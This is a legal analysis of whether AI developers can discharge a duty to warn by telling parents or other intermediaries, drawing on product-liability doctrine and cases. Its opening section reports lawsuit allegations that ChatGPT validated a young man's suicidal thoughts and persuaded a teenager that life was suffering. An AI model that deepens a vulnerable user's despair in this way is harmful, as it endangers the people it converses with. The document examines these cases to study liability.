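# Whether AI developers can discharge safety duties by informing parents or other intermediaries

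## The duty to warn and who stands between an AI developer and a user

The duty to warn is a rule of tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. A company that supplies a dangerous product must ordinarily warn people of the danger so that they can avoid the product or use it carefully. Courts in the United States have long let some suppliers warn an intermediary instead. A drug company may warn the doctor rather than the patient, and a chemical supplier may sometimes warn a factory and leave it to warn its workers. To discharge a duty is to meet it fully. Developers, the companies that train AI models and supply them to others, now face lawsuits over deaths and psychiatric injuries, and much may depend on whether they too can discharge a duty by informing an intermediary, such as a parent, a school, a hospital or another company.

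In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a fifteen-year-old uses a chatbot for homework and later, most evenings, to talk about being lonely. Months earlier, the developer had emailed the teenager's mother a safety guide, which explained that chatbots make mistakes and can seem human, and suggested questions to ask at home. She read half of it. Over several weeks, the chatbot's replies deepen the teenager's despair, and the teenager comes to serious harm. Whom did the developer have to tell about that danger? If telling the mother was enough, does it matter that she didn't finish the guide?

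OpenAI and Google both give parents guidance on their children's use of chatbots. In December 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* among its *AI literacy resources for teens and parents* (2025). *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* advises parents to explain that a chatbot can be wrong, especially about health or relationships, and to ask how the teenager feels after using it. Parents who link their account to the teenager's can set quiet hours and content controls, and can receive alerts "in certain rare situations involving acute distress". In an April 2025 email to parents of younger children, quoted by 9to5Google (2025), Google asked them to remind their child that its Gemini chatbot is not human, and admitted that its filters are "not perfect". Google repeats the admission on its help page for parents of children under 13. These children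 cannot use Gemini on a supervised account until a parent switches it on.

The harm also has real parallels, though so far they are allegations. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death by suicide of Mathias Habib, aged 15, whom ChatGPT had allegedly convinced, over months of philosophical conversation, that life was suffering. The lawyers did not mention any guide sent to the parents. In the same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and stress the claims it made to parents. A developer's statements to parents can therefore be grounds for suing it as well as a defence.

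### The chain from developer to user

Several parties may stand between the company that trained a model and the person using it. An app builder makes its own product, such as a tutoring app, on top of the developer's model. A deployer, such as a hospital, employer or school, provides an AI system to its own patients, staff or pupils. A parent may supervise the account. Each is a possible intermediary because they could pass on a warning or act on it. Few real cases involve all of them. A teenager with a ChatGPT account, for example, gets the product straight from the developer. Unlike a factory that buys a chemical, the mother in the invented case doesn't receive the product before it reaches the user.

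These parties also know and control different things. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what users have complained about. It controls the model's behaviour, the filters, the age checks and the settings available to everyone else. An app builder knows its audience and writes the standing instructions that the model follows inside the app, but it usually cannot inspect the training. A deployer decides who gets access and can train and supervise those users. A parent typically knows the child better than the other parties do, but knows the least about the model. Parents can take away the phone or change whatever settings the developer provides, but they usually do not see the conversations. The user sees the conversations in full, but may be too young, too ill or too attached to the chatbot to judge what is happening.

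Developers thus tend to know more about the product and intermediaries more about the user, but there are exceptions. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI had accumulated extensive data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If this is true, OpenAI had information about him that no intermediary had.

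### What an injured user must prove

A plaintiff can usually sue for negligence or under strict product liability. Negligence requires showing that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused actual harm. Strict liability requires showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. The law firm Epstein Becker Green cautions that claims about design and warnings can still lead a court to ask whether the maker acted reasonably.

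Courts recognise three kinds of product defect, which the Supreme Court of California set out in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), an asbestos case. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a product differ from what its maker intended. The textbook example is an exploding soft-drink bottle. A product can have a design defect even when it is made exactly as intended. California courts find a design defect if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction.

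Plaintiffs often allege both a design defect and a warning defect, and a jury can accept one claim and reject the other. The jury in *Webb*, for example, found a failure to warn but no defective design. A developer might answer the claim that nobody gave a warning by pointing to a message it sent to parents, but it is much harder to see how that message would help against a claim that the chatbot should have ended the conversation.

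A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the risk was "known or knowable" given the science of the time, that the supplier did not adequately warn of it, and that the lack of a warning caused the injury. In California, a supplier can defeat a negligence claim by showing that a prudent seller would not have warned, but this is no defence to strict liability if a warning was feasible. The Shamblin complaint closely follows the three elements. The parents allege that the danger of psychological dependency was known or knowable when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, that OpenAI did not sufficiently warn users of it, and that a proper warning would have made their son more sceptical and directed him towards human help.

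Whether a warning is adequate depends on its content as well as its delivery. In its tips for parents, OpenAI warns that a chatbot can give wrong answers and feel human, but it does not mention that a long conversation might itself deepen a teenager's crisis, which is the danger the families allege.

Causation may be harder still, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened with a better warning. ALFA International's *DANGER! DANGER! WILL ROBINSON* (2022), a seminar paper written from the defence side, describes a case in which a plaintiff was hurt when a corroded part of a boat's steering failed. The manual did not specifically warn of corrosion. The plaintiff still lost, because there was no evidence that the owner, or anyone else who maintained the boat, had ever looked at the manual, and so no reason to think a better warning would have been read.

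Some states ease this burden with the heeding presumption. Once the plaintiff offers evidence that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate one, and the defendant must then produce evidence to the contrary. The presumption grew out of a comment in the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The comment allowed a seller who had given a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. Courts reversed the idea to help plaintiffs who had received no proper warning. The 1998 *Restatement* called the old wording "unfortunate" and dropped it. ALFA International counted sixteen states that expressly recognised the presumption in 2022; the others had rejected it or had not settled the matter.

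A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the plaintiff never reads warnings, or knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. This is difficult when the user has died and can't be questioned. If the proper recipient of the warning was a parent, however, the parent can testify, and a developer's lawyers would presumably ask whether she opened the email. What counts as heeding a warning also depends on the product. Someone who heeds a warning on a meat grinder leaves the guard in place. Where the risk is inherent in the product, the only way to avoid it is not to use the product, so some courts in drug cases presume only that the doctor would have weighed the extra information. It is unclear whether a court should presume that the mother in the invented case would have closed the account, watched more closely, or had another talk with her child.

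A developer may learn of a danger only after millions of people have begun to use its model. The 1998 Restatement provides for a duty to warn after sale where a reasonable seller would do so. The test is whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can get a useful warning to them, and whether the risk justifies the effort. A developer whose users hold accounts could identify and reach them far more easily than a maker of boats. But states differ widely on this duty. ALFA International lists California, where many of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, among the states that do not impose it.

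### Five doctrines with similar names

A supplier accused of failing to warn can invoke several defences, which even lawyers confuse. Two concern what the user knows. Under the obvious danger rule, a supplier need not warn of a readily observable danger if it has reason to expect that the user will notice it. Under the sophisticated user rule, a supplier need not warn people who know, or should know, of a danger because of their training or skill. In California, a maker of air-conditioning equipment avoided liability under this rule after failing to warn a certified technician about a common refrigerant.

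Two legal rules address warnings given through an intermediary. Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of prescription drugs or devices may ordinarily warn the prescriber instead of the patient. The patient can obtain the product only through the prescriber, who weighs its risks for that patient. The broader sophisticated intermediary rule lets a supplier rely on an informed buyer to warn others. The supplier must actually have relied on the buyer to pass on the warning, and must have had good reason to, so the buyer's knowledge alone is not enough.

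Under the component parts rule, a part's supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product only if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it and that integration made the product defective and caused the injury. Courts do not expect the supplier to monitor every product that other companies build with its parts.

| Doctrine | What it turns on | What a developer would have to argue about the teenager |
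|---|---|---|
| Obvious danger | What any user can see | A fifteen-year-old could see the danger unaided |
| Sophisticated user | What a trained user knows | The teenager had relevant training or skill |
| Learned intermediary | The prescriber's judgement | A parent is to a chatbot what a doctor is to a drug |
| Sophisticated intermediary | An informed buyer, and reasonable reliance on that buyer | The developer reasonably counted on the mother to pass the warning on |
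| Component parts | Whose work caused the harm | The model was sound, and an app builder's product caused the harm |

The first two arguments look hopeless for most teenagers, and developers can use the last only where there is an app builder. They would therefore have to rely mostly on the two intermediary rules.

State courts do not use these names consistently, and the Supreme Court of California has called the terminology "notoriously confusing". It noted that courts in Florida and Texas have used "learned intermediary" for the broader rule about informed buyers, that courts applying other states' law have used "sophisticated purchaser", and that the highest court of Massachusetts has used "bulk supplier". Here "learned intermediary" means only the rule for prescription drugs and devices, and "sophisticated intermediary" means the broader rule, whatever a court called it.

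### Products, services and unfinished cases

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, and courts have not agreed that it is. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that for decades courts treated software as a service and handled complaints about it mostly under contract law. Courts then disagreed in the social media cases. In 2023 a California state court held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims, while a federal court in the same state found some of the platforms' functions similar enough to tangible goods to allow product claims. In 2025 a federal court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated a chatbot app as a product to the extent that the harm came from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it.

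In March 2026 it was still unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to language models, according to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A California court titled its coordinated proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which McWaters and Stubblefield see as a sign that courts are willing to apply product liability to chatbots, but the title is weak evidence because it settles no point of law.

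If a chatbot is a service, a plaintiff could lose the option of suing under strict liability but could still sue for negligence. That loss would probably hurt design claims more than warning claims, because in California even a strict liability claim for failure to warn depends on what the supplier knew or could have known.

A ruling that lets a claim proceed is not a finding of liability. Defendants commonly begin by moving to dismiss, and the court then decides only whether the plaintiff's claims are legally sufficient, as the site AI Laws notes of *Garcia*. The court takes the allegations as true and makes no findings of fact, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes of a case on AI-generated advertising. *Garcia* never got past this stage. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several other suits, and McGuireWoods observes that the larger legal questions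 remained open.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The jurors answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two each time, as Good Morning America reported. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The coordinated chatbot cases had produced no finding of liability by 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

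## How courts decide whether a warning to an intermediary is enough

A developer that had warned a parent, a school or an app builder would probably invoke the sophisticated intermediary rule. The rule has no list of approved intermediaries. A judge or jury decides whether the supplier acted reasonably in leaving the warning to someone else, given the product, the intermediary and what else the supplier could have done. Suppliers of ski bindings and of industrial solvents have won with this defence. An asbestos broker lost, and one of the solvent suppliers lost in a different case.

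### The test in the Restatements

The test comes from the 1965 and 1998 Restatements of the American Law Institute (ALI). A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but many courts have adopted these passages. Section 388 of the 1965 Restatement makes a supplier liable if it knows or has reason to know that a product is dangerous for its intended use, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Maynard and Crisci (1984) point out in *The Duty to Warn in "Toxic Tort" Litigation* that all three conditions must hold.

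Comment n, an explanatory note to section 388, covers suppliers that have informed only an intermediary. Fully informing the intermediary does not always satisfy the supplier's duty, because the supplier also needs "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. The comment describes considerations for judging this rather than fixed rules. One is the intermediary's "known or knowable character", which includes what the supplier could have found out as well as what it knew. Another is whether the intermediary would lose something by passing on the warning. The supplier must also weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the harm against the burden of warning users directly.

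The 1998 Restatement gives a shorter version in comment i to section 2, which its drafters meant to be the same in substance. It says there is "no general rule" for when a supplier may rely on an intermediary, and that the standard is "one of reasonableness in the circumstances". It lists three factors: the gravity of the risk, the likelihood that the intermediary will pass the information on, and the feasibility and effectiveness of warning the user directly.

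The Supreme Court of California explained what each factor covers in *Webb*, its 2016 asbestos case. Gravity includes how bad the harm would be and how probable it is, and a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take extra steps, such as asking how the intermediary warns people. The likelihood of a warning depends on the intermediary's knowledge of the hazard, its reputation for care, and its willingness and ability to communicate. Courts judge this likelihood by what a reasonable supplier would have known at the time. Feasibility concerns what the supplier can realistically do. For example, a supplier can print a warning on packaged goods but not on liquid delivered by tanker.

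There is no formula for weighing the factors, but in *Feasel v. Tracker Marine LLC*, a Utah boating case, Chief Justice Durrant (2021) inferred from them that the graver the risk and the easier it is to warn users, the more a supplier must do to warn them directly.

### The asbestos sale in *Webb*

William Webb worked as a warehouseman and truck driver for a pipe merchant. Between 1969 and 1979 he handled Transite, an asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

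Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States, made the pipe. It had known of the health hazards of asbestos since the 1930s, had its own research department and mined asbestos in Quebec. The defendant, Special Electric, was a broker that arranged in the 1970s for a South African mining company to ship crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, directly to Johns-Manville's plants. Special Electric earned a commission and never took possession of the asbestos. The formula for the pipe, called Transite, did not include crocidolite, but traces got in because Johns-Manville recycled broken pieces of other products into the pipe. A distributor then sold the pipe to Webb's employer, so several sales separated Special Electric from Webb, who fell ill.

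The jury found Special Electric liable for negligence and failure to warn. It assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. A supplier can therefore still be liable when an intermediary bears the largest share of the blame. The trial judge overrode the verdict and entered judgment for Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer. An appeals court and the Supreme Court of California both disagreed with the judge.

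The court formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule in this case. The rule has two parts, and the supplier must prove both. First, the supplier must have adequately warned its buyer, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Second, it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product. The defence is available against both negligence and strict liability claims.

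Special Electric based its defense on how much Johns-Manville knew. Johns-Manville certainly understood the dangers of asbestos in general, but no evidence established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. It was also unclear whether Special Electric had warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville required a warning label on every bag, but a supervisor at its Long Beach plant recalled no labels on the crocidolite bags until the early 1980s.

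The evidence of reliance was weaker still. The court found nothing in the trial record from which a jury could infer actual reliance, though it accepted that the way two companies dealt with each other could be enough, without a letter or contract clause. Special Electric had also never asked the judge to put the defence to the jury. And a former Johns-Manville employee had testified that the company failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s, so the jury could reasonably have thought any reliance misplaced.

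Because the rule requires actual reliance, a supplier that never considered who would warn the user cannot, after an injury, point to somebody who might have done it. The court held only that the evidence did not compel a ruling for Special Electric. It did not rule out that a supplier could reasonably have relied on Johns-Manville, and it expressly left open how the rule applies when the injured person is the buyer's own employee.

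### "Should have known" and the reach of information technology

Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should lose. But in a separate opinion, which one colleague joined, she objected to letting a supplier stay silent just because its buyer *should* know of a danger. In her view, the supplier should have to warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger.

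Cantil-Sakauye's main reason was cost. A supplier can warn its direct buyer about a hazard in the offer, the contract or the packaging for next to nothing. The majority had reasoned from the case of the air-conditioning technician, who should have known about the refrigerant. She thought the comparison poor because a seller knows who its buyer is and can warn it directly, while a manufacturer cannot check what every technician in the country still remembers from training. She also saw a danger in long supply chains, where every seller may assume that the next company already knows and so none of them may give the warning.

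Johns-Manville was her best example. Its expertise came from mining chrysotile, a different kind of asbestos from crocidolite. One expert at the trial put the risk from crocidolite at five times that of chrysotile, and another put it at 500 times. The majority answered that a seller need not tell a buyer what the buyer already knows. That is fair when the buyer does know, but it is harder to see why the same rule should apply when the buyer only should have known. The majority did call this exception to the duty to warn narrow.

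Cantil-Sakauye also disputed the majority's suggestion that suppliers of raw materials "likely have no way to identify ultimate product users". She replied that this was a question of fact, that the supplier had the burden of proof, and that the newest case the majority cited on the point was fifteen years old. Advances in information technology might by then allow suppliers to find out who was exposed to their materials and warn them.

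Her position on "should have known" lost, so it is not the law in California. A court can still accept the point about technology without departing from the majority's test, because feasibility was already one of the three factors and the majority tied it to what a supplier can realistically accomplish. A method of warning that was not feasible in 1975 may be inexpensive now.

### A ski shop and two users of solvents

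Feasibility mattered most in a case about rented ski bindings. In January 1981 Cathy Persons fell in deep powder while skiing at Mammoth Mountain in California. Her rented bindings did not release, and she injured her knee. Salomon, which distributed the bindings, knew that they did not work safely with thermoplastic boots like hers unless the boots were treated with silicone. It had not warned skiers, but there was evidence that it had warned the rental shop through technical manuals and courses for technicians, and had taught the shop how to recognise and treat such boots.

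In *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc* (1990), Persons argued that Salomon could have put a sticker on the ski binding. Justice Scotland rejected this argument because a sticker would not have helped Persons, who did not know that her boots were thermoplastic. Her own expert admitted that he would have trouble picking out such boots in a shop, and the test he favoured needed a special measuring device. Usable instructions would not have fitted on the binding. The shop's technician, however, met every customer, could examine the boots, and could treat them or refuse to rent the skis. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Salomon.

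Scotland compared the skier to a passenger in a light aircraft. An earlier court had refused to make the manufacturer post load limits in the cabin, because the safe load depends on conditions that the pilot has to judge. This reasoning fits an intermediary who makes a skilled decision for the user, but it is much weaker when the intermediary understands the product no better than the user does. Scotland also left open what Salomon owed to people who bought its bindings directly instead of renting them from a shop.

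In *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp*, Chief Justice Marshall of Massachusetts (2001) accepted the defence for solvents sold in bulk. In March 1989 an explosion at the Gotham Ink factory killed two workers and severely injured several others. A worker was pumping toluene, a highly flammable solvent, into a rusty drum on an ungrounded trolley when a static spark ignited the vapour.

The suppliers had sent Gotham safety data sheets, which covered sparks, static electricity and the reuse of old drums. They had good reason to think Gotham understood the sheets. It bought thousands of gallons of flammable chemicals a year, had equipment for draining off static, and issued safety sheets to its own customers. Federal workplace rules required it to train its staff. It held safety meetings, and a bilingual foreman and his son gave the warnings in Portuguese to workers who spoke little English. The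 jury could have found that Gotham was lax in practice, but there was no evidence that the suppliers knew this. The jury found for the suppliers, and the court upheld the verdict.

Marshall gave two main reasons for protecting bulk suppliers. First, a label on a tanker will rarely reach the worker who eventually handles the liquid, and warning every user directly would be "crushingly" burdensome because the solvents also go into petrol, nail polish remover and antifreeze. Second, bulk suppliers have little control over a factory's staffing or daily safety routine, while the factory has its own obligation to keep workers safe.

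The trial judge had gone further and told the jury to consider whether Gotham was in the "best position" to warn its workers. Marshall held that this was a mistake because it asked jurors to compare the two companies with hindsight, when the only issue was whether the suppliers had reasonably relied on Gotham. In Massachusetts, then, a supplier need not prove that the intermediary was better placed to give the warning, and by the same logic, proving it would not be enough.

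Four years later a Massachusetts appeals court upheld a verdict against Union Oil, one of the suppliers that had won in the Gotham case. The solvent was again toluene, which Union Oil had sold in bulk to a maker of toilet partitions. An employee there tried to take the lid off a drum with an acetylene torch, and the toluene left inside exploded. Two juries found for him, the first without hearing about the bulk supplier defence and the second after hearing about it.

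In *Tilton v. Union Oil Company of California* (2005), Union Oil objected that the judge had invited the jury to consider whether the company had made reasonable inquiries into the employer's safety practices. Justice Green saw nothing wrong with that. He relied on the part of comment n on degrees of danger. A supplier of something only slightly dangerous may assume that the buyer will pass on a warning, unless it knows the buyer to be careless. If the product is highly dangerous, it may be improper to trust a buyer the supplier knows nothing about. The supplier may then have to look into the buyer's character, unless it can rely on earlier dealings or the buyer's excellent reputation. It does not have to monitor the warnings the buyer then gives.

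Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be certain why Union Oil won once and lost twice. The solvent was the same and both buyers were employers. Union Oil's own conduct seems the most likely explanation. At least once, it delivered toluene to the partition maker by pumping it into unlabelled drums. It claimed to have sent safety data sheets but could not produce copies, and the judge told jurors they could hold this against the company.

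Salomon won because there was evidence that it had taught the shop about the exact danger and how to deal with it. Special Electric could not show that it had done anything similar, and one of its salesmen had given customers false reassurance. Distance from the user does not explain the results, since Special Electric was further from William Webb than Salomon was from Cathy Persons, and direct warnings were presumably harder for it to give.

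### What weakens or supports reliance

A supplier should be wary of an intermediary that gains by keeping quiet. Comment n describes a buyer who wants people to use the product and suspects that they would refuse if they knew the truth about it. According to the comment, as quoted by Maynard and Crisci, the supplier then has reason to expect or suspect that the information will not get through. The Supreme Court of California gave the example of a manufacturer that hides a component's danger because a warning would make its own product less attractive. Many honest businesses have such a motive, so having one can hardly be decisive.

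Signs that the intermediary is already failing to warn are more damaging to a supplier's defense. In California, a supplier cannot reasonably ignore known facts that point to a substantial risk that the intermediary will not pass the warning on. The Gotham jury likewise had to decide whether the suppliers had any reason to expect Gotham to be negligent. This gives suppliers a reason not to ask, since what they learn may count against them. That incentive is weaker because the test also covers what a supplier could have known, and because Green's ruling allows a jury to consider whether the supplier asked.

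Relying on an intermediary also does little good if the supplier has understated the risk, because the intermediary can pass on only what it understands. A Texas case from 2004 illustrates this. Raymond Gomez developed silicosis, an incurable lung disease, after years around abrasive blasting, in which workers clean metal by firing crushed flint at it. The flint supplier's bags said that the product "may be injurious to health" without proper protective equipment. The supplier had copied these words from a competitor, although one of the supplier's owners knew that the dust could kill. When Gomez asked his foreman about the label, the foreman told him that his hood and paper mask would protect him. But the dangerous particles pass through a paper mask, and Gomez did not always wear the hood when there was dust in the air.

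Some courts have tried to define how plain a warning must be. Maynard and Crisci quote one court that would reject a warning "unduly delayed, reluctant in tone or lacking in a sense of urgency". In the Utah boating case, Durrant held that a warning's intensity and detail must both match the size of the risk.

The best argument for relying on an intermediary is usually that the law already required it to give the warning. Comment n says that "modern life would be intolerable" if people could not count on others to do what they normally do, particularly when it is their duty. Scotland stressed that the ski shop was liable if it failed to warn its customers, and Marshall stressed the employer's obligations to its workers. The majority in *Webb* called such a duty significant, but Cantil-Sakauye found it odd that a supplier could skip its own duty to warn the buyer and then rely on the buyer's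 duty to warn everyone else.

A legal duty gives courts a reason to expect that an intermediary will act, but experience can show that it doesn't. Federal rules required blasting companies in Texas to provide respirators and train people to use them. Yet a 1974 survey of some 400 businesses, which Justice Hecht described in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, found the equipment in "generally deplorable" condition.

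### Who decides, and who has to prove it

In California and Massachusetts, the jury normally decides whether a warning to an intermediary was enough. A judge can decide instead only if nobody disputes the facts that establish reasonableness. Since the supplier also has the burden of proof, a developer that raised the defence under such rules would need evidence of what it told the intermediary, what it expected the intermediary to do, and why it expected that. A court would have difficulty settling these questions on an early motion to dismiss.

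Utah reaches much the same result through slightly different reasoning. In Durrant's case, the driver owned the boat and was not wearing the cord that cuts the engine if the driver falls out. The boat hit something and threw him and his passenger, Craig Feasel, into the water. It then circled with its engine running, and the propeller struck Feasel at least three times. The trial judge ruled that the makers of the boat and the engine did not owe Feasel a warning about this danger. Durrant held that a manufacturer always owes a duty to the ultimate user, including passengers. Whether it can satisfy that duty by warning someone else varies, and he sent that question back to the trial court.

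ALI's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022) notes that the ruling greatly widened a rule Utah had previously applied to pharmacists and drug makers. The ruling is unusual because the proposed intermediary was an ordinary boat owner, not a business or professional. Durrant did not say whether the manufacturers could rely on the owner, but he described the rule as one for intermediaries who are sophisticated or who know as much as the supplier, a standard few private owners could claim to meet.

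Texas courts treat this as a question of duty, which a judge ordinarily decides, and they decide it for a whole industry. In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, Justice Hecht reasoned that a flint supplier could owe workers a warning only if all similarly placed flint suppliers did. Suppliers did not have to warn employers, who already knew of the danger, but the court had no evidence on whether suppliers' warnings could in general reach workers effectively. It therefore threw out a judgment of about $2 million for Gomez and ordered a new trial. Justice O'Neill, dissenting, found this hard to reconcile with the majority's acceptance that a proper label would have cost the supplier almost nothing and would have prevented Gomez's injury. The Texas approach offers suppliers more certainty, since one ruling covers them all, but it gives less weight to what a particular supplier could easily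 have done for a particular user.

Other states are more lenient towards suppliers. *Limiting Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, a 2009 paper by the defence lawyers Sungaila and Mayer, reported that more than thirty states accepted some version of the defence. They wrote that in about a third of those states, the supplier owed the user no warning if the buyer knew or should have known of the hazard, while the majority used the Restatement's several factors. Their count predates *Webb* and the Utah decision, and they had an interest in showing that the defence was popular. Still, the division matters because a developer could win in some states by proving that a hospital or school understood the risks of a chatbot, but in others would still have to justify trusting that institution to warn anyone.

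### Questions to ask about an AI intermediary

Under the Restatement test, a court considering a developer's reliance on a parent, a deployer or an app builder would need to ask roughly the following:

- How serious is the harm, and how likely is it?
- What did the developer tell the intermediary about this particular danger, and does it have a record of having done so? Did it play the danger down?
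- If the developer said little, did the intermediary already know about the danger, or is the claim only that it should have known?
- Did the developer actually count on the intermediary to warn the user, and what in their dealings would prove it?
- Does the intermediary understand the danger well enough to explain it, and is it in contact with the user at the time when a warning would help?
- Does the intermediary have something to lose by passing the warning on?
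- Does the law require the intermediary to warn or protect the user? Did the developer know of any failure to do so, or could it have found out by asking?
- Could the developer have warned the user itself, and would that user have been able to understand the warning and act on it?

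## The case for letting developers rely on intermediaries

Under the Restatement test, a developer can't be sure in advance that telling a parent, a hospital or an app builder will be enough. The learned intermediary rule for prescription drugs is a more favourable precedent for people who think it often should be enough. Under that rule, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescriber doesn't have to show it had good reason to trust that particular doctor.

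### A phrase from a case the drug company lost

The law firm Reed Smith (1998) traces the rule to *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, a New York case from the 1940s. The rule's name comes from a later federal appeal, *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (reproduced on the legal site Go Syfert), which courts usually date to 1966.

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Only a small percentage of patients reacted this way, and nobody could predict which ones. A British journal first described the condition in October 1959. In 1960, Sterling, the drug's manufacturer, added the risk to a product card that its salesmen gave to doctors, but there was evidence that doctors seldom looked at these cards. Sterling did not write to every doctor about the risk until January 1963, the month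 after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

Sterling argued that a company has no duty to warn of a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people suffer. Other courts had accepted this for goods sold over the counter, partly because a label about an allergy is useless to buyers who don't know they have it. The appeals court replied that a prescription drug is different, because the patient's doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them, which gives an "excellent chance" of avoiding the injury, especially if it develops slowly. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court held that Sterling was liable if it had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, whatever the doctors had done, and upheld Cornish's $80,000 award.

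The doctor's role was therefore originally a reason to require a warning, and only later became the usual reason for not requiring a second one. The court's remark about slow injuries still helps developers, because the teenager in the invented case got worse over several weeks, long enough for a well-informed parent to notice.

The rule then spread to almost every state. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Texas, in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton*, found that the highest courts of at least thirty-five states had adopted the rule or cited it with approval, and that only West Virginia's had rejected it outright. In 2022 a court in Washington State wrote that every state had adopted the rule "in some iteration". That line is quoted in a state-by-state survey by Reed Smith, a law firm that represents defendants and says it strongly favors the rule. The survey also reports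 that California's highest court extended the rule to medical devices in 2024, in a case about a machine for electroconvulsive therapy.

The most careful statement of the rule is section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998). A drug maker must give reasonable warnings to the prescriber and any other medical staff who can use them to reduce the risk of harm. If it knows, or has reason to know, that they will not be able to do so, it must warn the patient directly. Section 6(d) therefore assumes that the intermediary can do something useful with the warning. It covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a defective design or a manufacturing fault.

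### Why courts leave the warning to the doctor

Courts have given four main reasons for the rule. The most important is that prescribing requires individual judgement. In 1974 Judge Wisdom, whom the Supreme Court of Texas quoted at length, described it as a decision "bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The doctor, unlike the manufacturer, knows both the drug and the patient. This matters because a side effect that is a good reason for one patient to refuse a drug may be a poor reason for another.

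The second is control of access. Patients cannot legally buy these drugs without a prescription, so they cannot bypass the doctor by accident, and a doctor who understands the risk can decline to prescribe them.

Courts also want to protect the relationship between doctor and patient. The Supreme Court of Arkansas reasoned in 1991 that patients rely on their doctor's advice and that a duty to warn them directly would interfere with this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, included that ruling in a collection from other states that it gave Arizona's highest court when the court was considering the rule. Reed Smith wrote more bluntly in a 1998 account that a patient given all the technical details could not evaluate them and might refuse a drug needed to stay alive.

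Finally, the Arkansas court thought it "virtually impossible in many cases" for a manufacturer to reach each patient. This may have been true when a company knew only which pharmacies had bought its pills. But in the flint case, the Supreme Court of Texas said that the rule does not depend on this difficulty. It explained that manufacturers might well be able to warn patients, but that patients are better off hearing about the risks from their own doctor. The modern defence of the rule is therefore about who gives the best warning, and it can hold even when manufacturers can easily email patients.

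### A patient who saw the company's video

*Centocor* concerned whether the rule still applies when the company speaks directly to the patient. Patricia Hamilton had had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the digestive system, for more than twenty years. When it flared up in 2001, her doctor prescribed a newer drug called Remicade. The only other option he saw was steroids, which had caused her problems before. The manufacturer, Centocor, had warned doctors in the package insert that Remicade could, rarely, cause a syndrome resembling lupus.

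Hamilton received the drug by infusion at another doctor's clinic. During the first infusion, a nurse showed her a video that Centocor had made for patients, in which a doctor described adverse reactions as "extremely rare". The video mentioned several side effects and told patients to talk to their own doctors, but left out the lupus-like syndrome. Hamilton later had severe joint pain and sued, alleging that Remicade had given her the syndrome and that the video had misled her. A jury agreed, and the trial court entered judgment for about $4.6 million. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment, holding that a company that advertises directly to patients can't avoid liability by relying on their doctors to warn them.

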